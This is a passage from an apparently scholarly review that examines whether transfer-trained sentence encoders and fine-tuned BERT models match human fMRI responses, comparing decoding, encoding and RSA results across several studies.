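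The objection from conflicting similarities applies at any length. Two vectors have only one cosine similarity, but different tasks need different ones. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) points out that a model that places paraphrases close together won't necessarily place a question near its answer, because the two use very different words. "Who thanked the doctor?" should be close to "the nurse thanked the doctor" in a search engine, but far from it in a system that separates questions from statements. ST5 and GTR show this conflict in practice. Training on search data raised retrieval scores by 6 points but lowered scores on similarity ratings by 4 and on classification by 6. A trained classifier can avoid the problem by reweighting the vector for each task, so the conflict mostly affects tasks that compare vectors directly.

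Developers have responded by letting one model give the same sentence different vectors for different tasks. EmbeddingGemma 2 accepts a short prefix that describes the task, such as a note that the text is a search query, and the prefix changes the vector. Anyone who compares such a model with a brain scan has to choose which task to name, and it isn't obvious which task best describes what a person does when reading quietly in a scanner.

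Word order is the remaining weakness. Kiros and colleagues trained a linear model on Skip-Thought vectors to predict how people would rate the relatedness of two sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. In one pair, the first sentence described a person performing tricks on a motorcycle, and the second described a performer tricking a person on a motorcycle. People rated the pair 2.6, but the model predicted 4.4. In the 2018 probing study, people spotted swapped words 98% of the time, while the best encoder without explicit training in grammar reached about 74%.

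The benchmarks of the time gave developers little reason to make encoders sensitive to word order. Conneau and colleagues compared more than 40 sets of sentence vectors and found that sets from which a sentence's words could be identified more accurately tended to score higher on every transfer task examined. An encoder could therefore score well on these tasks even if its vectors for "the nurse thanked the doctor" and "the doctor thanked the nurse" were nearly the same.

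## The 2018 comparison of transfer-trained and narrow models

The 2018 comparison began as a criticism of brain decoding. Gauthier and Ivanova argued that earlier studies tacitly assumed that the brain converts language into one shared semantic space that it then uses for many tasks, including some that don't involve language. Universal sentence encoders are an engineering version of the same idea. To show how little can be concluded about such a space from decoding results, they reran Pereira and colleagues' sentence experiment with seven sets of sentence vectors.

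### One test for seven sets of vectors

They took the scans of the eight people who had read the 384 encyclopedic sentences and fitted a separate ridge decoder for every combination of reader and model, 56 in all. The main strength of this design is that each reader's seven decoders used the same scans and differed only in the vectors they had to predict. Noisy scans or inattentive readers would hurt all seven models, so a reliable difference between two models has to come from their vectors or from how well ridge regression can predict them.

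The score was mean average rank, on which 0 is perfect and guessing gives about 192.

| Vectors | Training task | Group | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over words | reproducing how often words occur together | transferable | about 100 |
| Skip-Thought | generating the neighbouring sentences | transferable | about 100 |
| InferSent | judging entailment | transferable | about 100 |
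| DisSent | choosing the connective between clauses | transferable | about 100 |
| ConvS2S | translating English into French | narrow | worse than the four above, better than chance |
| Order embeddings | matching captions to photographs | narrow | worse than the four above, better than chance |
| Sentiment network | labelling film reviews | narrow | no better than chance |

The best four did not differ significantly from each other. With only eight readers, small differences could have gone unnoticed, but a large advantage for any one of the four would probably have shown up.

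Gauthier and Ivanova's paper does not state how they divided the sentences between training and testing. They very likely held some sentences out, because a ridge decoder usually achieves a much better rank than 100 on sentences it has already seen. Gauthier and Levy, who used the same scans a year later, report nested cross-validation, which means they also chose the strength of the penalty without using the test sentences.

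The sentiment network's failure is less informative than it looks, because encyclopedic statements express hardly any opinion. A network trained to separate praise from complaint is therefore unlikely to place a sentence about piranhas far from one about accordions. If its vectors for the 384 sentences are close together, it will be hard to decode the right one whether or not the brain registers tone. The result might have been very different if participants had read film reviews in the scanner.

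### Predicting one model from another

Gauthier and Ivanova then left the brain out and asked how closely the seven sets of vectors were related. They used regression to predict each model's vectors from every other model's, which gives 42 combinations, and measured the fit with r². In its usual form, for predicting model m′ from model m, this is

r² = 1 − Σᵢ ‖r(xᵢ, m′) − r̂(xᵢ, m′)‖² / Σᵢ ‖r(xᵢ, m′) − r̄(m′)‖²

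where r̂(xᵢ, m′) is the vector predicted for sentence xᵢ and r̄(m′) is the average of the model's vectors over all sentences. A perfect prediction gives 1, and a prediction no better than the average vector gives 0. The result depends on the direction. If one vector records topic and tone while another records only topic, the first predicts the second perfectly, but the second can't recover the tone.

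The four models that decoded best were closely related to each other, which makes their tied decoding scores less surprising. The scores are closer to a single result than to four independent ones. Suppose a linear map W turns GloVe vectors into good approximations of InferSent vectors, and a decoder with weights θ predicts GloVe vectors from a scan. Then the weights θW predict InferSent vectors from the same scan, without learning anything new about the brain.

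The cross-model regression suggests that the best four models succeed because of something they share. Two unrelated models could also reach the same rank by matching different parts of the brain's response, but the regression makes this unlikely for these four. One of them is an average of word vectors, which ignores word order, so what all four share can't include information that depends on it, such as the difference between "the nurse thanked the doctor" and "the doctor thanked the nurse".

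The models may overlap because different training tasks led them to similar content, or because they share inputs, architecture or training text. The second explanation clearly applies to some of them. Conneau and colleagues describe how InferSent takes GloVe vectors as input and leaves them unchanged during training. For DisSent, Nie and colleagues adapted InferSent's architecture, with the same 4,096 dimensions, and trained it on the novels that Skip-Thought had used. Skip-Thought best supports the first explanation, because its only obvious link to the other models is the novels it shares with DisSent.

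### The argument in four premises

The case for a connection between universal encoders and human sentence processing can be set out like this:

1. Brain scans predict the vectors of transfer-trained encoders better than those of narrow task models.
2. The encoders' aim of transfer is the reason for this advantage.
3. Better decoding shows that a model's vectors share more content with the brain's response.
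4. The shared content belongs to human sentence processing.

It would follow that vectors made to transfer capture aspects of how people process sentences.

Gauthier and Ivanova support only part of this argument, and they do not present it in this form. They say that the search for a universal sentence representation may be on the right track. But their main conclusion is a warning that decoding studies "vastly underdetermine the content of these representations", as well as the tasks they serve and the mechanisms that produce them.

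Both remarks rest on the same result, that four models with different training tasks, one of them a simple average, matched the brain about equally well. An optimist can take this as a sign that good general-purpose representations end up resembling each other and the brain. A sceptic can reply that if the test can't separate a model trained to judge entailment from one trained by counting neighbouring words, it can't show which of them the brain resembles. I see no contradiction between these readings, but the sceptic's needs fewer assumptions.

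The claim that better decoding means more shared content (premise 3) has some support. Pereira and colleagues ranked about 30,000 words by their similarity to each vector decoded from a sentence scan. For 24% of the sentences in experiment 2, at least one word from the sentence ranked in the top 1%. The median position of the sentence's best-ranked word was 96% of the way up the list, compared with 86% for random rankings. This test didn't use a short list of candidates, so the decoded vectors evidently contain some information about what the person was reading even when the choice isn't narrowed in advance.

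A decoder can have good rank accuracy and still predict vectors poorly. In *From brain space to distributional space*, Minnema and Herbelot (2019) rebuilt the decoder of Pereira and colleagues for the 180 single words and scored it in several ways. For the average participant, rank accuracy was 0.73, but the cosine similarity between predicted and true vectors was only 0.09. The r² was −0.46, which is worse than predicting the average vector every time. The predictions were closer to the right word than to most wrong ones, but far from all of them. A model can therefore gain rank accuracy because of how its vectors are spread out, without having more in common with the brain.

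The step from shared content to sentence processing (premise 4) is also open to doubt. Of the 5,000 voxels that Pereira and colleagues found most informative, only 21% were in the language network, and 19% were in the visual network. They took the small visual share as evidence that the decoded information was not mainly visual. But a decoder can also use the signal produced when a reader thinks about accordions after finishing the sentence.

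### How far seven models can support the first premise

The 2018 study directly measured only premise 1, the claim that transfer-trained vectors decode better. All four models in the transferable group beat all three in the narrow group, so the claim is correct for these seven models, but they are a very small sample for a claim about the two kinds of model in general.

If the grouping had nothing to do with decoding, any three of the seven models would be equally likely to come last, and the three narrow ones would do so about 3% of the time (1 in 35). Without GloVe, six models remain and the chance rises to 5%. Also counting InferSent and DisSent as one model, because they share an architecture, raises it to 10%. Scanning more readers would not change these figures, because they depend on the number of models.

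The models also differ in many ways besides their purpose. Vector size alone does not explain the differences in decoding, since GloVe's 300 dimensions and Skip-Thought's 4,800 gave about the same rank. Size could still distort individual scores. Pereira and colleagues note that some Skip-Thought dimensions influence the usual distance measures far more than others, so its rank may depend on a small part of the vector.

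Architecture is harder to rule out as an explanation. Conneau and colleagues trained seven architectures on the same entailment data, and their average transfer accuracy ranged from 78.6% to 83.7%. Models trained with a common alternative algorithm learned the entailment task faster but produced vectors that transferred less well. If such choices affect transfer when the task is fixed, they could affect decoding too. ConvS2S also has the disadvantage of producing a vector for each word, which researchers have to combine into a sentence vector after training. GloVe has the same limitation and did well, so this can't be a complete explanation either.

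Training data may matter most. The sentences used in the scanner covered 24 topics, from birds to natural disasters, so a model needs a broad vocabulary to represent them. Gauthier and Levy count 14,800 different words in a standard dataset of film reviews and 83,300 in one for entailment. Photograph captions are similarly limited to things that a camera can show. GloVe was trained on billions of words of web text, and InferSent benefits from that training because it takes GloVe vectors as input. The best four models may have done well simply because they had broad vocabularies. This explanation fits the translation network less well, since translation systems usually train on large and varied collections of text.

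The label "narrow" is partly a matter of judgement. *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language* (2015) also applies the caption-matching method to entailment and to recognising that one word names a broader category than another. It came close to the best entailment results of the time. The method is therefore general, but a network trained only on captions can still produce specialised vectors.

Transfer scores support the label "narrow" for two of the three training tasks, translation and captions. Conneau and colleagues report these scores for older encoders, not the ones Gauthier and Ivanova used. At classifying film reviews, an encoder trained on translation reached 64.7% and one trained on captions 61.9%, while averaged GloVe vectors reached 78.7%. The sentiment-trained encoder scored about as well as GloVe on most tasks, probably because it used GloVe vectors as input and retained information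 from them.

### The place of GloVe

GloVe is awkward to classify. Gauthier and Ivanova count it among the transferable models, which is reasonable because people reuse its word vectors for many tasks. Its averaged vectors also came within six points of Skip-Thought, an encoder designed for transfer, on the five SentEval tasks compared earlier.

Including GloVe makes the transferable group larger but weakens the explanation for the group's success. If vectors that were never trained to represent whole sentences decode as well as InferSent's, then training an encoder to produce reusable sentence vectors brought no measurable benefit on this test. Excluding GloVe doesn't help much, because the three trained encoders still failed to beat it as a baseline. The result fits a simpler claim, that scans predict vectors well when those vectors preserve the general meaning of a sentence's words. Wang,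 Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, found a similar limit in the baseline models for their benchmark of English language tasks, which did well when individual words gave strong cues but poorly on logical structure.

In their later paper, Gauthier and Levy say the 2018 result showed that training for different objectives leads to substantial differences in decoding. Their summary does not mention universality. Their own experiment kept one architecture and changed only the training task, which removes several of the differences that make the seven models hard to compare.

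Newer models have also outperformed simple word vectors instead of tying with them. According to *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, several studies have found that transformers, the type of network behind current large language models, explain brain activity better than fixed word vectors do. However, these results concern encoding, which Gauthier and Ivanova did not test.

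## Whether encoders that transfer better match the brain better

The second premise in the case for universal encoders is that their vectors decode well because developers built the encoders to transfer. If so, encoders that transfer better should also match the brain better, even among those built to transfer. Several teams have compared enough encoders to check this, and their results conflict.

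### Small comparisons in favour

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Sentence-Level Brain Decoding with Distributed Representations*, decoded nine kinds of sentence vector from the Pereira scans of five people who had read both sets of sentences. Five of the nine ignore word order, including the plain average of word vectors. The other four process the sentence as a sequence: Skip-Thought, its faster successor Quick-Thought, InferSent and GenSen. The team kept each passage whole when they divided the data, so neighbouring sentences never fell on both sides of the split. (Their counts vary: 168 passages with 637 sentences in one place, 176 passages with 627 sentences in another. The two experiments actually contain 168 passages and 627 sentences.)

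The table shows the pairwise accuracy of their ridge decoders. The transfer column gives the mean of the five SentEval accuracies listed earlier, using GloVe for averaged word vectors.

| Encoder | Transfer | Different topics | Different passages, one topic | Same passage | Same passage, language areas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 81.8 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.564 |
| Skip-Thought | 84.8 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.572 |
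| Quick-Thought | – | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.534 |
| GenSen | 89.0 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.580 |
| InferSent | 86.9 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.583 |

The four encoders with transfer scores rank almost the same on same-passage pairs as on transfer, with only GenSen and InferSent swapping places. This is mildly encouraging for the premise, but with four encoders, chance would produce agreement at least this close one time in six. The swap may not mean much either, because the transfer score belongs to the full GenSen, while Sun and colleagues used a version trained only on translation and parsing.

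That version of GenSen, which learned largely from translation, beat Skip-Thought at all three levels. Gauthier and Ivanova's translation network, which they had counted as narrow, decoded poorly. Translation can evidently produce vectors that decode well, so the 2018 network's poor result probably had more to do with its architecture, or with how its separate word vectors were combined into one sentence vector, than with its training on translation.

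Gauthier and Ivanova also found no difference between InferSent and averaged word vectors, whereas Sun and colleagues found a clear one. This is partly because Sun and colleagues used a harder test, which required distinguishing sentences from the same passage. Two sentences about an accordion share many words, so their averages are similar and a richer encoder has room to do better. Gauthier and Ivanova used mean rank, which mostly reflects topic. But the difficulty of the test can't be the whole explanation, because InferSent and GenSen also led when Sun and colleagues ranked all the sentences. Sun and colleagues selected a separate set of 5,000 voxels for each encoder, which may have magnified small advantages. The choice of regression is a less likely cause, because InferSent and GenSen were still ahead on same-passage pairs when the team dropped regression and matched sentences to scans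 by their patterns of similarity.

InferSent's lead is less clearly due to language processing. Sun and colleagues reordered the words in the sentences while keeping them grammatical and preserving their meaning, and found no significant change for the encoders that use word order. When they restricted the decoders to language areas of the brain, InferSent's lead over averaged word vectors on same-passage pairs shrank from 0.10 to 0.019. The two experiments contain 873 such pairs, so the remaining lead is about 17 pairs per reader. In visual areas the lead was 0.095, partly because the averaged vectors scored 0.485 there, slightly below chance. Some of InferSent's lead could therefore come from mental images, or simply from how much of the screen a sentence filled.

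The group's follow-up, *Neural Encoding and Decoding with Distributed Sentence Representations* (2020), covers 12 models in both encoding and decoding. In encoding, transformers consistently beat all the bag-of-words vectors and the other sentence encoders that learn without labels, a group that excludes InferSent. The differences between models came partly from granularity, meaning how finely their vectors distinguish meanings, which fits the pattern for same-passage pairs. Transformers are a mixed case for the premise, however, because on MTEB, averaged BERT vectors classified texts better than averaged GloVe vectors but did worse at similarity ratings and retrieval.

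A comparison with many more readers also favoured sentence encoders. In Seyfried and Li (2020), *Comparing Sentence-Based and Word-Based Semantic Space Representations to Brain Responses*, 52 people read five explanatory texts of about 30 sentences each at their own pace, while an eye tracker recorded which words they looked at. The researchers applied RSA to each text in 13 regions of the left hemisphere, which gave 65 comparisons. Sentence-BERT matched the brain best in 44 of them, Skip-Thought in 21 and averaged GloVe vectors in none. (Their chart instead shows 63% and 37%, which would be 41 and 24.) Each text covers a single subject, such as how electrical circuits work, so differences in broad topic can't have improved the match. The 65 results are far from independent, though, because they all come from the same people.

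### A larger comparison against

Balabin and colleagues tested the relation between transfer and brain match more directly. They compared 12 encoders, three from each of four families of training, with four brain networks, using both encoding and RSA. The networks were the language network, the vision network, a task network that is active during demanding tasks, and the default mode network, which is less active during tasks and which researchers have linked to introspection and meaning.

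| Training family | Encoders | Encoding accuracy, language network | Encoding accuracy, vision network | RSA, language network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing words | BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa | 0.607 | 0.631 | −0.005 |
| Predicting the text that follows | Skip-Thought, GPT-2, "GPT-3" | 0.623 | 0.654 | 0.051 |
| Comparing meanings | S-RoBERTa, supervised SimCSE, Sentence-T5 | 0.595 | 0.622 | 0.031 |
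| Contrastive, mostly without labels | unsupervised SimCSE, DiffCSE, DeCLUTR | 0.575 | 0.595 | −0.001 |

Skip-Thought, the oldest encoder in the set, had the best RSA score in the language network. Its encoding accuracy was nearly equal to that of Sentence-T5, which scored highest on that measure. The contrastive family had the lowest average encoding accuracy in all four networks, even though such encoders had recently done well on SentEval.

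The model labelled GPT-3 is text-embedding-ada-002, which OpenAI sold for search and similarity, so it fits poorly in the same family as GPT-2. Moving it to the contrastive family would raise that family's average in the language network to 0.590, which would still be the lowest by a small margin.

Balabin and colleagues then correlated the encoders' average scores on seven SentEval tasks with their RSA scores and found no significant correlation (r = −0.11). If better transfer made encoders match the brain better, the correlation should have been clearly positive.

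The correlation of −0.11 is weaker evidence against the premise than 48 independent points would provide. It uses one point for each encoder in each network, but there are only 12 encoders, and each has a single SentEval score. If the 12 encoders are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.50, so the study rules out a very strong positive relation but not a moderate one.

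The two scores also measure different things, since SentEval's classifiers can reweight the dimensions of a vector and RSA can't. An encoder may therefore contain the information needed for both the benchmark and the brain and still have a poor RSA score. Most of the seven tasks also concern sentiment, which the encyclopedic sentences used in the scanner hardly express. Balabin and colleagues left out SentEval's similarity tasks, which would have been closer to what RSA measures, because some of the encoders had already been trained on such data.

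Encoding avoids the first of these problems, but it gives the premise little more support. Balabin and colleagues note that Schrimpf and colleagues had already found no correlation between encoding scores and GLUE, another collection of language tasks. MTEB scores are also available for a few of the encoders that Balabin and colleagues tested. In those scores, SimCSE's contrastive training greatly improved similarity ratings, especially with labels. Encoding accuracy in the language network, however, fell from 0.598 for averaged BERT vectors to 0.579 for SimCSE without labels and 0.567 with them. Sentence-T5 was the best of these encoders on both measures, so there is no simple inverse relation either.

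### The effect of vector size

Unlike the SentEval scores, vector length correlated with brain match, at least in encoding. Balabin and colleagues suggest that longer vectors compress the text less and so keep more information. Vector length varies widely among encoders (768 numbers in a standard BERT, 4,800 in Skip-Thought), so a difference in brain match between encoders with different training objectives can be due to vector length.

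It is natural to assume that longer vectors simply give the regression more to work with, but the mathematics is less straightforward. The ridge prediction for a new passage with vector x can be written as

ŷ = xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y

where X holds the vectors of the training passages and Y the brain responses to them. The vectors enter this formula only through xᵀXᵀ and XXᵀ, which contain dot products between passages. Every prediction is a weighted mixture of the training responses, and the dot products determine the weights. Balabin and colleagues had 96 passages and trained on about 77 at a time, so the regression could use at most about 77 independent directions. A vector of 768 numbers already has ten times as many dimensions as that.

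Extra dimensions can still help if they make the dot products reflect distinctions that the brain also registers. They can also help merely by weakening the effect of the regression penalty λ. Multiplying every vector by a constant c has the same effect as dividing λ by c². If the individual numbers are of similar size, vectors with more dimensions have larger dot products, so a fixed penalty constrains the regression less. Balabin and colleagues gave the penalty the same weight for every encoder. They varied the regression settings for GPT-2 and saw little change, which suggests that this effect isn't the main cause, but they did not repeat the check for the other encoders.

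The intrinsic dimensionality of a set of vectors, meaning how many of their dimensions vary independently, may matter more. Points on a crumpled sheet of paper, for example, have three coordinates but an intrinsic dimensionality of two. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) compares different layers of the same networks and reports that layers with higher intrinsic dimensionality predict brain activity better. The layers of a network normally produce vectors of the same length, so length can't explain that result. The richness of the vectors might, and training for transfer could increase or reduce that richness.

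Vector size has a different effect in decoding, because each added dimension is another number to predict from the scan. A dimension without a counterpart in the brain then adds noise to the distances. Sun and colleagues got worse decoding results with Skip-Thought than with InferSent at every level, although Skip-Thought's vectors are longer. This helps explain why Skip-Thought did well in one study and was mediocre in the other.

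### Whole passages and single sentences

Sun and colleagues matched single sentences, while Balabin and colleagues combined the four sentences of each passage. Averaging four responses reduces noise but removes the comparison between sentences from the same passage, on which the encoders had differed most. About 97% of passage pairs in experiment 2 come from different topics, so passage-level accuracy mainly measures how well an encoder predicts the response to a topic.

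Another test by Balabin and colleagues supports this reading. They deleted the first and last sentences of each passage, left the brain data unchanged, and recalculated the encoding accuracy. Removing half the text changed average accuracy by between −0.039 and +0.020, depending on the encoder. Replacing the same sentences with random ones from other passages lowered accuracy for all 12 encoders, by up to 0.090. Two sentences are apparently enough to establish the subject, and the details in the other two contribute little to the score.

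This could explain why Sentence-BERT scored higher than Skip-Thought in Seyfried and Li's study, while its close relative S-RoBERTa scored lower than Skip-Thought in the language network here (0.051 to 0.082). Both studies used RSA, but theirs compared sentences within a single text, while this one compared passages on many subjects. An encoder that separates related sentences well may not be the best at capturing how topics such as musical instruments, birds and disasters relate to each other. The studies also used different readers and brain regions, so this is only a likely explanation.

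An encoder can get a high encoding score in regions that do not specialise in language. All 12 encoders predicted the vision network more accurately than the language network, and Skip-Thought's RSA score was 0.142 in the vision network, compared with 0.082 in the language network. Balabin and colleagues think this is because people pictured the concrete objects in the passages. Decoding gave the opposite order when Sun and colleagues decoded InferSent vectors for sentences on different topics, reaching 0.906 from language areas and 0.846 from visual areas. The two results are compatible if language areas hold more of the information in the vectors, while the response of visual areas is simpler or less noisy and therefore easier to predict.

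### Benchmarks for large language models

Studies of large language models have found much stronger relations between test scores and brain match, but those tests grade a model's answers, while SentEval and MTEB test how useful its vectors are for new tasks.

Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, applied RSA to 23 models and five readers from the Pereira data. Similarity to the brain rose with scores on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and on three other evaluations. Within the Llama 2 family, it rose from 0.221 at 7 billion parameters to 0.257 at 70 billion. These correlations are higher than those of Balabin and colleagues, but the material was also easier because it included 180 single concepts as well as 627 sentences. If they all went into one table of distances, about 35% of the pairs compared a single word with a sentence,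 and a model could score much higher just by distinguishing words from sentences. The researchers also used 1,000 randomly chosen voxels per reader, so the results don't specifically concern language areas.

Model size complicates all such correlations, because larger models tend to do better on tests. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) reports that brain alignment correlated with world knowledge, but also with the logarithm of model size, at 0.95. A correlation that high makes it nearly impossible to separate the contribution of knowledge from that of size.

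Later studies disagree about which abilities matter. AlKhamissi (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, concludes that the brain's language network corresponds better to formal competence (command of a language's rules) than to functional competence (using language for things such as reasoning). *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity as well as larger ones, and that linguistic competence and brain alignment were not consistently related.

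*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest correlation. Across 36 language models, alignment with the brain correlated at 0.89 with the score on a general leaderboard. But the participants were looking at photographs when they were scanned, so the result may show that better language models organise the content of scenes more as people do. It does not settle how people process sentences.

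The most relevant recent evidence has the same limitation. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) used scans of eight people who had viewed 906 photographs. The researchers described each photograph in six ways and turned the descriptions into vectors with five models. Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding, two modern text encoders tuned for retrieval, classification and similarity, outperformed BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 in both encoding and RSA. They also came closer to the viewers' judgements of which photographs were similar. Before the encoding analysis, the researchers compressed the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, so raw vector length is less of a worry than in the 2023 study.

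The premise predicts this result, which is the opposite of the 2023 finding that the encoders with the most benchmark-oriented training matched the brain worst. However, the brain regions were visual areas that respond to faces, bodies and places, and the participants read no descriptions. The two encoders also differ from the other three models in age, training data and underlying network. Comparing Qwen3 Embedding with the plain Qwen3 language model would have shown much more clearly what the embedding training contributed.

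### General-purpose vectors as decoding targets

Researchers who build decoders have adopted general-purpose encoders for practical reasons. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) uses LLM2Vec, which turns a language model into a text encoder with 4,096 dimensions, because it represents sentences well. Collas and colleagues recorded three French speakers listening to podcasts for about 30 hours each. For about every two seconds of speech, they computed a Qwen3-Embedding-8B vector of the last 20 words. Their decoder predicts these vectors from the scan and uses them to find the right podcast segment among all segments from the session. They wanted an encoder that does well at retrieval and similarity because their own task is retrieval.

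Other projects need vectors that they can turn back into words. *Brain2Text Decoding Model Reveals the Neural Mechanisms of Visual Semantic Processing* (2025) predicts text-embedding-ada-002 vectors of image captions from brain scans of people viewing the images, then uses a second model to reconstruct text from them. *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026) predicts a multilingual model's vector for each token instead of a single sentence vector.

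These choices are weak evidence about whether the encoders resemble the brain. An encoder that keeps the vectors of different sentences well apart makes it easier to identify the right segment from a noisy prediction, regardless of how the brain represents sentences. A useful test of whether encoders that transfer better also match the brain better would be to decode the same recordings with a dozen encoders of varying benchmark rank, but none of these four projects was designed to do that.

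### A fairer test

A fair test of the premise would vary transfer and hold as much else as possible constant. The encoders should start from the same network and produce vectors of the same length, or at least vectors that can be compressed to the same length. ST5 and GTR would be a good pair because they start from the same language model, but ST5 is better at similarity ratings and GTR at retrieval. Comparing two layers of one network also keeps the training data and vector length the same. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) uses this design to study context. For each reader, it compares the encoding scores of a multilingual BERT's input vectors with those of its final layer, which takes context into account.

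Comparisons with the brain need the same care. Researchers should test all encoders on the same readers, the same voxels and the same level of difficulty, and report results for sentence pairs from one passage separately from those for pairs on different topics. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) follows several of these rules with the Pereira data. It keeps sentences from one passage on the same side of the split, selects the penalty using only the training data, and compares models only within a single set of recordings. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) cites evidence that how researchers extract a vector from a network can by itself strongly affect the scores.

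Finally, the transfer tasks should suit the measure of brain match. Regression scores should be compared with tasks that train a classifier on the vectors, and RSA scores with tasks that directly compare distances between vectors. The tasks should also use the kind of content that people read in the scanner, which for the Pereira sentences is mostly facts about the world.

Even a strong correlation from such a test would not show what causes it. Training for transfer might make vectors more brain-like, or richer vectors might both transfer better and match the brain better. Researchers have to intervene to find out, as *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) did by deliberately training models to predict brain activity less well. BERT's ability to predict words did not change significantly, but the altered models did worse on other language tasks.

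## Changing the training task while keeping the network fixed

Researchers can test whether transfer matters by fine-tuning copies of a single network, BERT, on different tasks and comparing all the copies with the same brain scans. Fine-tuning trains a network further on a particular task after pre-training, the stage in which it learns from large amounts of text. The copies have the same architecture, vector length and pre-training, all of which differed among the seven models of 2018. If vectors decode well because their training aimed at transfer, tuning BERT to a narrow task should make decoding worse.

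This design has two limitations. Every copy starts as a general network, so the experiment measures what narrow training adds or removes. A network with only narrow training might behave differently. Each task also has its own dataset, so differences between copies can come from the texts rather than the tasks.

### Four tasks and one network

Gauthier and Levy ran this experiment on the scans of the eight people who had read the 384 encyclopedic sentences. They fine-tuned BERT on four tasks: recognising paraphrased questions, answering questions about a passage, judging entailment and labelling the sentiment of film reviews. They used BERT's output for a marker placed before the first word as the sentence vector. Averaging the outputs for all the words gave similar results.

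Each tuning run used only 8,000 examples (250 steps of 32), about 2% of the entailment dataset. Gauthier and Levy ran the tuning eight times for each task because random factors in training can lead to different networks.

They scored decoding by average rank and by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and true numbers in the vector. Squared error can mislead when comparing networks because it depends on the scale of their vectors. If tuning halved every number in every vector, the error would fall to a quarter of its value, although the decoder would have learned nothing more about the sentences. Average rank would stay the same, because it depends only on the angles between vectors.

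On average, tuning made decoding worse on both measures. The decline was significant for question answering, entailment and sentiment, but not for paraphrase. Most of the change came within the first 100 steps, about when the networks learned their tasks. The p-values are extremely small, but they come from counting every combination of reader and training run as a separate observation, and there were only eight readers.

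The sentiment result is stronger evidence than the corresponding 2018 result, because a limited vocabulary could explain the 2018 network's poor decoding. BERT had already learned a broad vocabulary in pre-training, and brief training on film reviews still made decoding worse.

The entailment result is harder to explain, because InferSent also learned from entailment and was one of the best encoders in the earlier decoding studies. One difference is that InferSent's encoder started with GloVe vectors and random weights, so it had no knowledge of how words combine that training could damage. InferSent also has to compress each sentence into a vector before comparing the two, whereas BERT normally receives both sentences together and can compare them word by word. BERT's version of the task therefore doesn't train it to produce a good vector for a single sentence. Whether entailment training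 produces representations that transfer to other tasks can thus depend on the network.

### Training on scrambled text

Gauthier and Levy also designed training tasks to find out which information matters for decoding. Each was a variant of BERT's pre-training task, filling in missing words, and used text from novels. They shuffled the words within each sentence in one version and across a whole paragraph in another. A third version kept the word order but trained BERT to predict only the missing word's part of speech, which removes much of the pressure to represent meaning. As a control, they continued the ordinary training on intact text.

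Training on scrambled text improved decoding. The version with shuffled paragraphs beat the original BERT and averaged GloVe vectors on both measures. The control and the part-of-speech task lowered the squared error but did not significantly change the average rank. Extra training on novels therefore can't explain the whole gain from scrambling.

To check what scrambling had removed, they used a syntactic probe, which looks for a linear transformation of BERT's word vectors that makes the distance between two words match the number of grammatical links between them. In "the nurse thanked the doctor", for example, "nurse" and "doctor" are two links apart because each is linked to "thanked". The better the probe can reconstruct the grammatical links in new sentences, the more syntactic information the vectors contain in a simple form. During training on scrambled text, decoding improved but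 the probe's accuracy fell steadily, showing that BERT was losing information about syntax. The probe's accuracy still stayed well above its accuracy for GloVe vectors.

Gauthier and Levy do not conclude that the brain ignores syntax, and they offer three other explanations:

- fMRI may be too slow to pick up syntactic processing. They point out, however, that earlier fMRI studies did find traces of it, including responses that varied with the length of the grammatical phrases in a string of words.
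- The scans may contain syntactic information in a form that a linear decoder can't read.
- Participants were told only to read each sentence and think about its meaning, so they may have read superficially.

The scoring could also explain much of the result. Average rank mostly measures whether the decoder has found the right topic, and predicting a missing word from a shuffled paragraph mostly requires recognising the topic. The 384 sentences include no pair like the nurse and doctor sentences, which differ only in word order, so an encoder that gives up syntax for a clearer representation of topic loses very little on this test.

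Gauthier and Levy also used RSA to compare the tuned copies with each other. Separate runs on scrambled text produced similar distances between sentences. Runs on the four standard tasks agreed less, even when the task was the same. A narrow task evidently leaves much of the sentence vector undetermined, so random factors in training affect the result.

### Ten tasks compared by encoding

Oota, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Language Taskonomy*, asked a similar question in the other direction, by predicting brain activity from the vectors. They used the five people who had read both sets of Pereira sentences and compared ten tasks. The best predictions came from networks tuned for these four:

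- coreference resolution, which means working out which expressions refer to the same thing
- named entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and organisations
- shallow parsing, which divides a sentence into short phrases
- semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what to whom

In every brain region, at least five of the ten tuned networks predicted activity better than the original BERT. Gauthier and Levy found in 2019 that tuning made the match worse, but the two studies agree on the tasks they share. Question answering, entailment and sentiment, the three tasks that significantly worsened decoding in the 2019 study, were also among the weakest here. In the left-hemisphere language network, coreference significantly outperformed all three. Gauthier and Levy did not test any of the four tasks that did best in encoding.

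The results probably also depend on whether a study predicts brain scans from the network's representations (encoding) or the representations from the scans (decoding). If tuning for shallow parsing adds information about phrase boundaries that the scans do not reflect, it will harm decoding more than encoding. Oota and colleagues say that their results aren't directly comparable with the decoding study's.

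Their comparison is also less controlled than it appears. They used networks that other people had already tuned on datasets of different sizes. The summarisation network was a version of BART, which has a different architecture from BERT. The penalty in the regression was the same for all networks, so tuning that only made the vectors longer could have raised a network's score.

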